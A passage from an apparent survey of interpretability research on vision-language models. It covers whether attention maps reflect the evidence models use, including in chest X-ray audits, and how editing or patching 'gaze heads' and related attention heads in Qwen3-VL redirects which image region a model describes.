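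Berger and colleagues measured where attention goes in four models, using 1,800 pairs of images and questions. They averaged the attention to each patch over the words of the answer, then divided a region's share of the attention by its share of the patches. A value of 1 means the region gets attention in proportion to its size. The last row gives this ratio for boxes that people drew around the parts of the image needed for the answer.

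| | Patches on the image border | All other patches | Highest single patch |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-VL-8B | 1.20 | 0.92 | 6.64, top left |
| InternVL3.5-8B | 1.18 | 0.95 | 2.29, bottom left |
| GLM-4.1V-Thinking | 1.50 | 0.82 | 7.79, top right |
| Nemotron-Omni | 1.43 | 0.87 | 3.86, top right |
| Human boxes | 0.53 | 1.14 | 1.87, not on the border |

In all four models, the brightest patch is in a corner, while the evidence tends to be near the middle. These figures average over every layer and head, and a few well-chosen heads may match the evidence much better. But the brightest patch in a map averaged over all heads is often an attention sink.

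### An audit on chest X-rays

If a model reports an enlarged heart and its attention map highlights the heart, a doctor may take the map as evidence for the report, even if the map is misleading. Sadanandan and Behzadan (2026), in *Attention Without Grounding*, tested whether such maps are reliable. They mainly studied MedGemma-4B, Google's medical vision-language model, in its original form and in versions fine-tuned to answer consistently when a question is reworded. They also tested the general-purpose Qwen3-VL-8B and two chest X-ray models, LLaVA-RAD and CheXagent. For comparison, they used Grad-CAM, which traces a classifier's output back to regions of the image, to produce maps for two conventional image classifiers trained on chest X-rays.

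The first test used 637 X-rays on which radiologists had drawn boxes around the findings. Sadanandan and Behzadan averaged the attention from the last text token over layers 10 to 20 and kept the top tenth of the image tokens. They then compared how well those tokens covered the true box and three kinds of decoy. For the original MedGemma, coverage was lowest for the true box, at 0.037, compared with 0.042 for a shifted box, 0.048 for a box of random size and 0.052 for a random box far away. The pattern was the same for both kinds of fine-tuned version and for other choices of layer. For LLaVA-RAD, coverage of the true box was only 1.2%. Attention sinks near the border would produce this result, since the heart and lungs fill the middle of a chest X-ray, but they did not test that explanation.

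The second test used 643 images in which radiologists had outlined the abnormal area pixel by pixel. No map from a vision-language model had more than 22% of its total inside the outline. Qwen3-VL's attention never peaked inside it. The original MedGemma's attention peaked inside it in 7.2% of cases, and fine-tuning raised this to up to 42.9%.

Sadanandan and Behzadan pass both classifiers because the classifiers' maps did significantly better than shuffled ones. But MedGemma's maps also beat shuffled ones in most of the conditions tested. One classifier placed 20.9% of its map inside the outline and peaked there in 37.5% of cases, about the same as MedGemma's best attention map. Judged by the masks alone, it is hard to see why the classifiers should pass and the fine-tuned MedGemma fail.

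In the third test, Sadanandan and Behzadan measured what the answers depended on by making an occlusion map of each X-ray, covering one patch of a 16 by 16 grid at a time. For Qwen3-VL, they used an 8 by 8 grid to save memory. They then compared each occlusion map with the attention map by Spearman correlation, which is 1 if the two maps rank the patches identically, 0 if the rankings are unrelated and −1 if one reverses the other.

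| Model | Correlation of attention with occlusion | Occlusion map's mass in the true box | Attention map's mass in the true box |
|---|---|---|---|
| MedGemma, original | −0.098 | 0.148 | 0.087 |
| MedGemma, five layers fine-tuned | −0.050 | 0.147 | 0.085 |
| MedGemma, all layers fine-tuned | −0.168 | 0.180 | 0.091 |
| Qwen3-VL-8B | −0.117 | 0.031 | 0.198 |
| LLaVA-RAD | +0.137 | 0.005 | 0.066 |

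These correlations are statistically distinguishable from zero but very weak. Even at the strongest, −0.168, a patch's attention rank accounts for less than 3% of the variation in its occlusion rank. On a second set of 300 X-rays, the MedGemma correlations were slightly positive, between 0.05 and 0.06. Attention therefore seems to have been nearly unrelated to which patches mattered, rather than reliably higher on the patches that mattered less.

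In MedGemma, the radiologist's box mattered more to the answer than the attention map suggested, and in Qwen3-VL it mattered less. LLaVA-RAD has the only positive correlation in the table, but it hardly uses the image. When it received only the text, 99.1% of its answers stayed the same, so few of them depended on any patches that a map could show.

Fine-tuning all of MedGemma's layers made its attention peak inside the outline far more often, but it did not correlate any better with the occlusion results. A radiologist comparing the maps would probably have preferred the fine-tuned model's because of where they peaked, even though that has little to do with how the model reached its answers.

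The third test has two weaknesses. First, an enlarged heart, like the bus, spans several patches, so the occlusion map may miss some that matter, and noise in that map would push the correlation towards zero. Second, Sadanandan and Behzadan do not report an occlusion correlation for the classifiers, so there is no evidence that a good map would have scored well. They ran a related test that reveals or deletes pixels in the order given by the map. One classifier's map beat a random order by 0.024 on a scale from 0 to 1, a significant but small margin, and the differences for the vision-language models were no larger.

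CheXagent does not expose the attention weights that such a map needs, so Sadanandan and Behzadan covered the radiologist's whole box and, for comparison, a random region of the same size. The effects did not clearly differ on the first set of X-rays (0.038, with a confidence interval that included zero). On the second set, covering the box had a much larger effect than covering the random region (0.568 with grey fill and 0.692 with blur). The same model can therefore rely on the right region in one hospital's images but not in another's.

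### Sharp attention and correct answers

People also read attention maps as a sign of reliability, assuming that an answer is probably right if the model attended strongly to the right object. *Where Reliability Lives in Vision–Language Models* (Mann, Saravanan and colleagues, 2026) and *Visuals Lie, Consistency Speaks* (Mann, Xia and colleagues, 2026) test this assumption. The papers are by overlapping teams and report the same experiments, so they count as one body of evidence. The experiments used LLaVA-1.5-7B, PaliGemma-3B and Qwen2-VL-7B, which are all small and now old.

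Mann and colleagues described each map by its entropy, which is low when attention is concentrated, and by the number of separate clusters of attention. Over 3,090 questions, the correlation with a correct answer was −0.012 for entropy and 0.001 for the number of clusters. Combining attention features from the most influential heads explained at most 8% of the variation in correctness in PaliGemma and less than 1% in the other two models.

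The full maps do contain some information about whether an answer is correct. A small neural network trained on labelled examples of LLaVA's maps from all 32 layers told right answers from wrong ones with an AUC of 0.725. A classifier that used the model's hidden state at a single layer reached 0.956. Checking whether a map looks focused would not show a person what the first network used.

The correlations are near zero because sharp attention is sometimes a sign of a correct answer and sometimes irrelevant, and the effects cancel over a mixed set of questions. When PaliGemma was asked whether a dog was wearing a collar, its attention was tightly focused on the dog, which wore a red collar, but it answered "No". In about 15% of 100 wrong answers from LLaVA, attention was concentrated on the relevant object. In about 22% of the correct answers it was scattered, mostly on questions about the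 whole scene, such as whether it was a rainy day.

*Seeing but Not Believing* (2025) also reports that the deeper layers of vision-language models often attend to the evidence even when the answer is wrong. *SPD-Faith Bench* (2026) describes cases in which the model attends to the right region but gives it the wrong attribute in its text, and others in which its attention misses the region altogether. A reader could detect only the second kind of error from the attention map.

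The attended patches may still have been relevant. When Mann and colleagues masked the 30% of patches with the most attention, accuracy fell by 8.2 percentage points in LLaVA and 11.3 in PaliGemma. They take this as evidence that attention is necessary for extracting visual features. But hiding almost a third of an image would probably reduce accuracy somewhat whichever patches were masked, and neither paper reports the effect of masking a random 30%. Without that control, the drops don't show that the most-attended patches mattered more than others.

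### Models trained to ground their attention

The best results for attention maps come from models whose training shaped their attention. *Decompose, Look, and Reason* (Zhu, Cheng and Zhao, 2026) added a small module to Qwen3-VL-8B-Thinking. The model writes a sub-question, the module uses it to attend to the image, and the model receives 32 vectors of visual information before it continues. During training, the module received an extra reward if the final answer was correct and the module's attention resembled a map from a separate image-and-text model.

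Zhu and colleagues tested the module's map on V*, the set of questions about small details. With the full image, the model answered 83.8% correctly. Masking randomly chosen regions lowered this to 77.7%, and masking the same number of the most-attended regions lowered it to 36.5%. The gap between the two masked scores is far larger than any in the X-ray audit, and the random control rules out the explanation that any mask would do as much damage.

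However, the map comes from the added module, not the language model's own heads. Masking the image also hides the evidence from those heads, so the test shows that the module finds the evidence but not that the evidence reaches the answer through the module. V* also suits the test because the evidence in its images is small enough for a mask to cover. Since Zhu and colleagues did not run the same test on the original model's attention, we can't tell how much of the result comes from the training.

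*NAS-PO* (An, Xiang and colleagues, 2026) trains the language model's own attention. It adds to GRPO, a reinforcement learning method in which the model writes several responses to a question and learns from those that reach the right answer. NAS-PO makes larger updates for responses that attended more to the image, and it also trains the model to keep the attention patterns of successful responses. An and colleagues compared the two methods on Qwen3-VL-8B.

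Their maps use the last layer's attention, averaged over heads, with a correction for sinks. They identify filler words in the response, meaning words that depend little on the picture, and average the attention from those words to get a baseline $\rho^{\text{sink}}$. They then subtract this baseline from the attention $\rho$ of each word and discard negative values:

$$\tilde{\rho}(j) \propto \max\left(0,\ \rho(j) - \rho^{\text{sink}}(j)\right)$$

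If the word "the" gives a corner patch as much weight as the word "bus" does, the method removes that patch from the map. Finally, it combines the words' maps, giving more weight to words that attend more to the image.

To test the maps, An and colleagues took questions that the model had answered correctly, painted over either the top 15% or the bottom 15% of patches, and counted how many answers became wrong. The share that became wrong was 31.4 points higher for the top patches than for the bottom ones after training with NAS-PO, and 13.5 points higher after GRPO. Random patches would have been a stricter control than the bottom ones, because many of the questions involve diagrams, where the lowest-ranked patches may be blank paper. But the weak control can't fully explain NAS-PO's advantage over GRPO, since both models went through the same test.

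Nobody trained the GRPO model's attention directly. Its gap was 26.9 points on MMMU-Pro, a set of college-level questions, and 0.9 points on MMK12, a set of school mathematics and science questions. So the same model's attention map can be informative for one kind of question and close to useless for another. Some of the difference may also come from questions that the model can answer from the text alone, where no patch has much effect.

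Training can also improve the match between a map and a model's words without improving the attention. Berger and colleagues rewarded Qwen3-VL-8B when two chosen heads attended to the objects that its reasoning mentioned. After training, the reasoning was about a third shorter and referred to larger regions, which are easier to match. When they ran the old and new models on identical text, the two heads gave the mentioned regions 46.2% of their visual attention in both models. Across all the heads in that layer, the share rose only from 61.2% to 62.1%. The model had mostly learned to mention what it already attended to, so the closer match was weak evidence that its attention had changed. The method was still of some use, since the model's average score over 25 benchmarks was 64.3, compared with 63.5 for the same training without the attention reward.

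### When to trust a map

An attention map suggests which image patches matter, and masking patches tests whether they do. Suppose a model needs a street photograph to name the colour of a bus. A researcher subtracts the attention that filler words give to each patch, then masks the 28 brightest tokens on the resulting map. Separately, the researcher masks several random regions of the same size. If the answer changes only when the mask covers the bright region, the answer depends on something in that region. If the answer never changes, the map may be wrong, or the image may also show the colour elsewhere.

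For a single photograph, this check makes the map almost redundant, since the deletions already show which patches matter. The map is worthwhile when there are many images. A researcher could check a choice of heads and layers on a few hundred questions, then use it on thousands more with one run per question, whereas occlusion on a 16 by 16 grid would take 257 runs per question. The check applies only to that model and that kind of question. A hospital that changes its model, or starts to use X-rays from another clinic, would have to repeat it.

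## Redirecting a description to a chosen image region

In work from June 2026, Gandikota and Bau edited 100 attention heads in Qwen3-VL-8B whose attention moves to whatever the model is describing. They call these gaze heads. An attention map averaged over all of a model's heads mixes heads like these with others that don't follow the question. When Gandikota and Bau forced the gaze heads to attend to one panel of a comic strip, the model described that panel in 83.1% of cases.

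### Six panels in a row

Gandikota and Bau tested their edits on 500 six-panel comic strips because the panels have an obvious order in which to describe them. A photograph has no such order, so it's hard to tell whether a model's attention is in the right place at a given word. One OpenAI model wrote the scenes and another drew them. The main character and drawing style stay the same within a strip, but each panel shows a different action in a different setting, with different objects and no text. A strip measures 1,536 by 256 pixels, so Qwen3-VL represents it with 384 image tokens, 64 for each panel.

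Before examining single heads, they looked for the layers that control reading order. They put a random letter on each panel and asked the model for the letter on a given panel, once normally and once after an instruction to read the comic in reverse. Subtracting the model's internal states in one run from those in the other gave a vector for each layer. Adding a layer's vector during an ordinary run made the model answer as if reading in reverse, but only in layers 20 to 28. At the best layer, it flipped 97.0% of answers.

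The same recipe worked poorly for other orders. Six panels can be arranged in 720 ways, and only full reversal produced a vector with a strong effect, although the model followed all 720 orders perfectly when the prompt stated them explicitly. A single vector therefore doesn't explain how the model finds panel 4 when asked about it. Attention heads were the natural thing to examine next, because each can attend to a different place for every question.

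### The gaze score

To find the heads, Gandikota and Bau used a separate set of 500 strips and asked what was happening in the first panel from the left, then the second, and so on. Let $A_h(k,j)$ be the average attention that head $h$ gives to the image tokens of panel $j$ when the question is about panel $k$. The gaze score is the average of the six entries in which the two panels match:

$$G(h) = \frac{1}{6}\sum_{k=1}^{6} A_h(k,k)$$

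A head that puts 0.55 of its attention on whichever panel the question names scores 0.55, and one that puts 0.10 on every panel regardless of the question scores 0.10. Because a head's weights sum to 1, a head that ignores the question can score at most 1/6, or about 0.167. A higher score means that the head's attention changes with the question. A lower score could come from either a head that follows the question weakly or one that always spreads some attention over the strip.

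Most of the 1,152 heads score 0.05 or less, but a few score above 0.5. The search covered the whole network, and the highest-scoring heads are mostly in layers 20 to 28, the same layers that responded to the reversal vector. Even when the question names no panel, the top 100 heads attend to the panel the model is describing, and they shift from panel 1 to panel 2 within a few words of the text doing so. When the prompt specifies reverse order, their attention starts at panel 6 and moves backwards. A random set of 100 heads does not show this pattern.

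This is only a correlation. The heads' attention might determine what the model describes, or it might result from processing elsewhere in the model that determines it.

### Moving the attention of 100 heads

Gandikota and Bau tested this by biasing the 100 gaze heads towards one target panel and away from the other five. They targeted each panel of the 500 test strips in turn, for 3,000 strip-target pairs. For each pair, they asked the model, "What is the main action or event happening in this comic strip? Answer briefly."

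For one strip, the unedited model described a girl doing various activities, including painting a mural and playing the violin. With the gaze heads redirected to panel 4, it described a woman cooking in a kitchen, and with them redirected to panel 6, a person reading a book. For another strip, the unedited model described a dog's camping adventure. After the edit, it described a person paddling a boat on a lake, a crab playing with a dog, or a campfire, depending on the panel chosen.

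With the gaze heads edited, the answer matched the target panel in 83.1% of the 3,000 pairs. The same edit on 100 random heads gave a match rate of 14.6%. On all 1,152 heads, the rate was 0.9% because the output was mostly unreadable. When the model narrated the strip instead of answering a question, editing the gaze heads gave a match rate of 79.4%.

An edit that successfully redirects the description can still damage the text. In a strip about a cat, directing the heads to the second panel produced "Cat digs, digs, digs, digs, digs, digs," which describes the correct panel but repeats one word. The answers also tend to lose context from the rest of the story. For example, the girl with the violin becomes "a person" because the edited heads no longer attend to the panels that establish who she is.

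### How the scoring works

Claude Sonnet, a language model from Anthropic, judged the answers. It was given the strip and the new answer, but not the target, and chose the panel that the answer described best. Incoherent answers counted as misses. The judge had to assign even vague answers to a panel, so about one in six of them would have counted as a hit by chance. If every answer that didn't follow the edit were assigned at random in this way, a score of 83.1% would mean that the edit had actually redirected about 80% of the answers.

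Another rule matters more for the controls: if more than 90% of the words in the old and new answers were the same, the pair counted as a miss and did not go to the judge. This rule can reject a correct answer. For the cat strip, the unedited model's answer was "Cat discovers treasure map", and the answer was the same when the gaze heads attended to panel 1. That pair counts as a miss, even though panel 1 does show a cat finding a map.

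An edit with no effect would therefore score close to zero, not the 16.7% that a random guess would get. This makes the comparison with random heads a little unfair, but by at most 16.7 points. An unchanged answer describes the same panel whichever panel the researcher targets, so the rule can wrongly reject at most one of a strip's six targets. Adding those points back would raise the control from 14.6% to 31.3%, still far below 83.1%.

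The choice of control heads makes a bigger difference. The 14.6% comes from heads drawn at random from layers 20 to 35, excluding the gaze heads. Heads from the lowest 5% of gaze scores did about the same, at 14.7%. But heads from the lower half of the ranking redirected 38.6% of answers, more than twice the chance level. It isn't clear why, since these heads hardly follow the panels by the gaze score. Perhaps pointing any large group of heads at one panel leaves the model with less information about the other five. The gaze heads' advantage is between 44.5 and 68.5 percentage points, depending on the control, so choosing them clearly helps, but some of the effect doesn't depend on them.

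### The number of heads and the strength of the bias

Gandikota and Bau compared the gaze score with two earlier ways of choosing heads. Deng and Yang's Image Heads pay unusually high attention to the image for their layer. Kang and colleagues' Localization Heads also attend to the image, but are ranked by how tightly that attention is concentrated in one place. Both methods look at a head's attention in a single run, whereas the gaze score is higher for heads whose attention lands in the right place as the question changes. The table gives the share of answers that moved to the target panel after the same edit to the top heads of each ranking.

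| Heads edited | Gaze score | Image Heads | Localization Heads |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 45.3% | 10.0% | 24.3% |
| 50 | 63.2% | 36.2% | 41.7% |
| 100 | 83.1% | 69.0% | 60.2% |
| 150 | 75.6% | 60.8% | 59.5% |
| 200 | 73.0% | 58.2% | 58.8% |

The gaze score has its largest relative advantage when few heads are used. Among the top 10 heads in each ranking, the only overlap is one head shared by the gaze score and Localization Heads. Among the top 100, the gaze heads share 43 heads with the Image Heads and 26 with the Localization Heads, and 13 heads are in all three sets. The other 57 Image Heads are not gaze heads, yet the full set of 100 Image Heads redirects 69.0% of answers. This suggests that 100 is a convenient cut-off in the ranking and doesn't separate out a distinct group of heads that alone can redirect answers.

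Accuracy peaked at 83.1% with 100 heads, compared with 76.3% with 75 heads and 79.4% with 125. It falls beyond 100 heads, probably because the edit starts to disturb heads that the model needs to write fluent text. The 83.1% is the best of several trials on the same 500 strips. Picking the best trial usually overstates accuracy somewhat, so a new set of strips would probably give a slightly lower score.

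A stronger bias redirects more answers, up to a point. A bias of 1, which multiplies the target panel's odds against the other panels by about seven, redirected 33.2% of answers. Biases of 10 and 100 both redirected 79.8%, 1,000 redirected 76.8%, and 10,000, the value used for the main results, redirected 83.1%. At 100 the target panel already has practically all the attention, so the later differences can't come from a stronger pull towards it. Rounding may contribute to them. The model ran in bfloat16, a number format in which neighbouring values near 10,000 are 64 apart. If the program adds the bias in that format, the differences between the scores of the panel's tokens disappear, and the head attends to all 64 tokens equally. That would be a different edit from the one at 100, where a head can still give more weight to the most relevant part of the panel.

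The best set of heads also depends on the task. Gandikota and colleagues recomputed the gaze score on their strips of shapes and letters, and 57 of the top 100 heads were the same as on comics. When they had the top 100 heads take their content from a different image, the model wrote that image's letter in 93.4% of cases with the new ranking and 50.0% with the comics ranking. Park, Choi and colleagues (2026), in *Retrieval Heads Meet Vision*, ranked heads by how much attention they give to the correct object while the model writes the coordinates of a box around it. Switching off the top heads in this ranking damaged box-drawing more than switching off Localization Heads did. In both studies, the heads worked best on a task similar to the one used to select them. This may also explain some of the gaze score's lead over the two older rankings, because the gaze score is computed from questions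 about panels and the test is also about panels.

### Changing the target in the middle of a description

If gaze heads control which region the model describes, redirecting them while it writes should change the subject of the text. Gandikota and Bau had the model narrate a strip for 300 tokens and changed the target panel every 50 tokens. They used scrambled orders in which no panel is in its usual place, and applied the bias only while the model was writing.

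The order in which the model described the panels had a rank correlation of 0.87 with the order of the targets, where 1 means identical. The model usually finished what it was writing about one panel and moved to the next within a few words. The edit didn't change how the model organised the text. It still numbered its descriptions "1, 2, 3" as if it were reading from left to right, even when "Panel 1" contained the scene from panel 5.

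A second round of judging gave a weaker result. The judge read all six segments of a narration without knowing the schedule and named the panel that each segment mainly described. With the gaze heads edited, the judge's answers matched the target in 71.1% of segments and had a correlation of 0.59 with the schedule. With random heads, the match was 16.4% and the correlation was −0.14. An unedited narration would give roughly the same correlation, because left-to-right order has an average correlation of −0.2 with such schedules. Editing random heads left the model's usual left-to-right order almost intact, with a correlation of 0.98, compared with 0.26 for the gaze heads.

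The longer texts also have flaws. In one run, a narration about children exploring a forest and a cave reached a ninth item for a six-panel strip, and items 7 and 8 were identical.

### Photographs and small objects

The heads were identified using comic strips, but they also work on photographs. While the model described a desk scene, the heads attended to the easel, the plant and the globe as it mentioned each one. When the model had to list the objects in a scene, pointing the heads at one region mostly limited the list to objects in that region, though the model again repeated itself ("Tree, House, barn, boat, boat").

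For a larger test, Gandikota and Bau used the COCO dataset, in which people have drawn boxes around everyday objects. They directed the gaze heads' attention to one box and asked the model to name the main object "in this part of the image".

| Size of object | Number of objects | Gaze heads | Random heads |
|---|---|---|---|
| Large | 8,897 | 80.3% | 36.6% |
| Medium | 12,569 | 76.2% | 19.4% |
| Small | 1,986 | 61.7% | 18.6% |
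| All | 23,452 | 76.5% | 25.9% |

The control is highest for large objects, which a model would often name as the main object anyway. The scoring is also more generous than it was for comics, because here the judge knew the target and accepted any answer that named the right category. If a photograph shows four people, "a person" counts as correct for any of them.

Small objects are harder, and the table understates the difficulty. Before the test, Gandikota and Bau removed boxes smaller than 750 square pixels because they contain too few tokens for the bias to work on. That excluded 8,329 of the 10,315 small objects, or 81%, so the 61.7% covers only the largest of them. At a photograph's original size, even those boxes have roughly the area of a single image token, so the result is surprisingly good. But it is little evidence of how well the method works on tiny details, such as a distant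 sign or a number on a jersey, where someone might most want to direct a model's attention.

Success also varied with the wording of the comic-strip question. Across five versions, it ranged from 64.7% for "Describe this comic briefly" to 83.1% for the standard wording. With random heads, it stayed between about 7% and 16%. The main result therefore reflects both the best of the five wordings and the best number of heads.

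### Other models and the frozen-encoder hypothesis

Gandikota and Bau repeated the search and the edit on nine more models and reported the number of heads that worked best for each.

| Model | Heads edited | Gaze heads | Random heads | Difference in points |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-VL-2B | 10 | 68.6% | 1.3% | 67.3 |
| Qwen3-VL-4B | 75 | 72.9% | 1.5% | 71.4 |
| Qwen3-VL-8B | 100 | 83.1% | 14.6% | 68.5 |
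| Qwen3-VL-32B | 500 | 70.2% | 12.0% | 58.2 |
| Ovis1.5-8B | 100 | 68.7% | 13.0% | 55.7 |
| Qwen2-VL-7B | 90 | 66.2% | 0.0% | 66.2 |
| InternVL3.5-8B | 140 | 62.7% | 31.0% | 31.7 |
| LLaVA-1.5-13B | 160 | 39.0% | 13.8% | 25.2 |
| LLaVA-NeXT-7B | 100 | 35.3% | 26.7% | 8.6 |
| Bunny-3B | 10 | 8.3% | 0.0% | 8.3 |

Gaze heads must be found separately in each model. Gandikota and colleagues took the positions of the 8B model's gaze heads and edited the heads at those positions in smaller models from the same family. This redirected the answer in 56.0% of cases in the 4B model and 10.0% in the 2B model.

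InternVL3.5 has a higher success rate than LLaVA-1.5 (62.7% against 39.0%), but their advantages over random heads are much closer, at 31.7 and 25.2 points. When the edit covered only 50 heads in InternVL3.5, random heads did better than gaze heads, by 40.7% to 36.0%. In Qwen2-VL, editing random heads turned nearly every answer into junk, so the 0.0% success rate for that control reflects broken output rather than the model keeping to its original description.

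Gandikota and Bau hypothesize that the differences come from how the image encoders were trained. They say the developers of the Qwen, Ovis and InternVL models trained the encoder together with the language model, while LLaVA-1.5, LLaVA-NeXT and Bunny use a frozen encoder, whose parameters stay fixed while the rest of the system is trained. A frozen encoder may produce image tokens that are too vague about location for a small set of heads to pick out one panel. Their best evidence is a comparison of Bunny and Ovis, which both start from a SigLIP encoder. Bunny, with its encoder frozen, reaches 8.3%, while Ovis, with its encoder trained, reaches 68.7%. Size is unlikely to explain Bunny's failure, since an InternVL3.5 model with 2 billion parameters reached 64.0%.

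But Bunny and Ovis also have different language models and training recipes, and the frozen-encoder models tend to work at lower resolution. The shape of the strips was another problem, because the standard software for several of these models crops a wide picture to its central square, which would have removed five of the six panels. To prevent this, Gandikota and Bau squeezed the whole strip into a square, leaving each panel a sixth as wide as it was tall. This badly distorted the drawings LLaVA had to describe, but Ovis and InternVL performed adequately on equally distorted drawings, so distortion can't be the whole explanation.

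Two other sources make the hypothesis less convincing. LLaVA (2024), the project behind LLaVA-NeXT, lists baseline settings for a 7-billion-parameter version in which the second stage of training updates the full model, including the encoder, which trains at a tenth of the language model's learning rate. These settings come from a series of comparison experiments and may not match the model that Gandikota and Bau tested. If they do, LLaVA-NeXT has a trained encoder, yet gaze heads barely work in it.

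The other evidence comes from Park and colleagues, who studied eleven models built on eight different language models. They set the output of 20 heads to zero and asked the model to draw a box around a described object. In Qwen3-VL-8B, this reduced accuracy from 91.3% to 20.4%, while zeroing 20 random heads left it at 91.1%. In LLaVA-NeXT-Llama3-8B, accuracy fell from 85.8% to 5.8%. For LLaVA, they reused the head positions they had found in Magma-8B, which has the same language model but a different encoder.

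At least this LLaVA model relies on a small set of heads to locate objects, and the positions of those heads seem to depend more on the language model than on the encoder. This is evidence against the hypothesis that LLaVA's image tokens are too vague for such heads to form. It doesn't refute the hypothesis, because a model may need certain heads even if they can't redirect its answer, and the two groups tested different versions of LLaVA-NeXT. A decisive test would compare two models that differ only in whether training updates the encoder, an experiment Gandikota and Bau call for but did not run.

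### Questions with one right answer

The standard question asks for the main event in a strip that shows six events, so any panel could supply a reasonable answer, and the unedited model often mentions several. The question about photographs is even more open, because "this part of the image" refers to nothing until the edit picks out a part. In both tests, the edit settles which region the question is about and doesn't have to overturn an answer that the image clearly supports. If someone asks for the colour of the only bus in a street photograph, and the edit directs the gaze heads to a green van, the 83.1% result is no reason to expect the answer "green".

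Gandikota and colleagues ran a stricter test, using questions with one right answer, such as "What is the letter inside the star?" Qwen3-VL-8B normally answers these correctly 98.9% of the time. Rather than adding a bias, they replaced the queries of the 100 gaze heads from the comic strips with queries from a run in which the answer was in another panel. The model then gave the letter from that other panel, a wrong answer, in 64.2% of cases. This rose to 74.0% with 32 heads chosen for their effect on this task, and never exceeded about 2% with random heads. Redirection can therefore change the answer to a specific question, though it works less often than on open-ended questions.

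The model is harder to redirect when it has to list several answers. Gandikota and colleagues asked it, for example, for the letter in each star, and used the 32 heads to point it at a chosen panel for its next letter. If that panel held a star that the model had not yet listed, the model gave the panel's letter in 88.2% of cases. This fell to 22.4% if the panel held a different shape, and to 0.6% if the model had already listed the panel.

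The resistance to wrong shapes depends on how well the heads' queries match the keys of the panel's image tokens. When the heads also received keys from an image in which the panel contained the right shape, the model followed them in 85.1% of cases. The bias that Gandikota and Bau use sets the attention weights whether or not the queries and keys match, so it might overcome this resistance where replacing the queries does not.

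The gaze heads can redirect an answer even though the model rarely needs them to read the image at the last token of the prompt. When Gandikota and colleagues blocked the top 200 gaze heads from the image at that token, the model still gave the right letter in 98.9% of the cases it had answered correctly without the block. It had already read the letter from the image at earlier tokens, between the name of the shape and the end of the prompt.

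## How the model selects the region it reads

Gaze heads read whichever region their queries match, so an earlier step in the network must shape those queries. In November 2026, Gandikota and colleagues traced this process in Qwen3-VL-8B, from the name of a shape in the question to the letter in the answer. Separate groups of heads find the right panel, carry its location to the end of the prompt and read its contents. An edit can act at any of these stages, and how well it works depends on the stage.

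### A different letter for each kind of information

The experiments use activation patching with pairs of panel strips, as described earlier. In this example, the target question asks for the letter inside the star and the source question for the letter inside the heart.

| | Panel 1 | Panel 2 | Panel 3 | Panel 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| **Target image** | circle, R | star, T | heart, P | square, K |
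| **Source image** | star, G | circle, M | square, H | heart, D |

Without a patch, the target run gives T. Copying the source's finished answer gives D, copying the location "panel 4" gives K, copying the request for a heart gives P, and copying the source's layout gives R.

The prompt ends with "Answer:", so the model produces the letter from the colon. Gandikota and colleagues copied the colon's whole residual vector, one layer at a time. Copying it at any layer up to 20 left the answer as T in at least 99.6% of cases. At later layers, K became the usual answer, peaking at 78.6% in layer 24, and from layer 30 the model answered D in at least 95% of cases. The colon's residual vector therefore encodes a location for several layers before it encodes a letter.

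The name of the shape was the only other token whose vector, when copied alone, changed the answer. It carried the request (P) up to layer 15 and the location (K) around layer 20, though only in 36.1% of cases. The model therefore begins to select the region before it reaches the end of the question.

### Finding the panel and carrying its location

Gandikota and colleagues then searched for the heads responsible at these two tokens. The table uses the letters from the example. In every row, the same number of randomly chosen heads from the same layers produced the expected letter in at most 0.1% of cases.

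| State copied from the source run | Heads | Expected answer | Share of cases |
|---|---|---|---|
| Queries at "star" | 8 | P | 81.0% |
| Image keys read at "star" | 8 | R | 83.1% |
| Both the queries and the image keys | 10 | K | 95.0% |
| Head outputs at "star" | 16 | K | 85.9% |
| Values that the colon reads from the text | 16 | K | 87.5% |
| Queries at the colon | 32 | K | 74.0% |
| Image values that the colon reads | 32 | M | 93.7% |

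The binding heads are the 16 heads, in layers 15 to 21, whose outputs move the location at "star". Their queries encode the requested shape, and the image tokens' keys encode the shape in each panel. The heads select the panel whose keys match their queries. When the binding heads read the source's image values instead, the answer stayed T in 95.4% of cases, so they pass on where the star is, not what is written inside it.

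The same heads select the region when the question identifies it by a colour or an object. Patching their outputs changed the answer in 96.9% of cases for questions such as "What is the letter inside the red circle?", and equally often for "What is the letter next to the cat?" When the question refers to "the red star", each word controls a different attribute of the target. In 78.6% of cases, patching the queries at "red" changed only the target colour, and in 85.9%, patching them at "star" changed only the target shape.

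Another 16 heads, the relay heads, mostly in layers 19 to 23, move the location to the colon. To check that they carry the binding heads' result, Gandikota and colleagues ran the model with only the binding heads' outputs replaced by those from the source. They then gave the relay heads in an otherwise unedited run the values from this patched run, and the answer changed to K in 89.0% of cases. In the reverse test, they kept the binding patch but gave the relay heads their original values, and the answer went back to T in 99.8% of cases. When they blocked the relay heads' attention to the text, the model kept its original answer in only 7.8% of cases, compared with 99.8% when they blocked random heads instead.

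Within this model family, larger models depended less on these heads. The same block left 3.0% of answers intact in the 2B model, 28.0% in the 4B model and 100% in the 32B model. Patching the 32B model's relay heads still moved the location in 84.0% of cases, so those heads can carry the location even though the model has other routes for it.

### From the panel to a word

The 32 heads in the last two rows of the table are gaze heads chosen for this task. Their queries contain the location, and their values supply the letter. When Gandikota and colleagues changed the location encoded at "star" but kept the gaze heads' original queries, the answer stayed T in 98.4% of cases. The model still answered correctly in 95.1% of cases when only the word "star" and these 32 heads at the colon had access to the image, compared with 4.8% when random heads replaced the 32.

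The gaze heads retrieve a concept, which later layers turn into a word. To separate the concept from the word, Gandikota and colleagues asked the model, in English, German, French or Chinese, for the shape of a coloured marker. They then projected the heads' combined output onto the model's vocabulary. When the question was in German, the top entry was the shape's English name for every image.

When the gaze heads' outputs were copied from a run about a different image in a different language, the model named the source run's shape in 82.0% of cases, always in the target run's language. Patching another 16 heads, the language heads, changed the language in 95.3% of cases and never changed the shape. The feed-forward networks in the last three layers write the word itself. When these networks were held at their original values, patching the language heads changed the language in only 0.9%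 of cases.

Which heads carry the content depends on the kind of content. When the panels held small drawn objects, the outputs of the same 32 gaze heads carried the source's object in only 9.8% of cases. A new search on that task found a set of 32 heads that did so in 86.1% of cases, and only 14 of them were in the original set. An edit tuned on letters may therefore fail on pictures, even when it directs attention to the right place.

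### Keeping its place in a list

If the question asks for the letter inside each star, the model also has to keep track of which stars it has listed. It recomputes this at each step from the letters it has already written. It can't update a running record after every answer, because a result computed at one layer can reach later tokens only at a higher layer. Each update would have to happen at a higher layer than the last, and the model would soon run out of layers.

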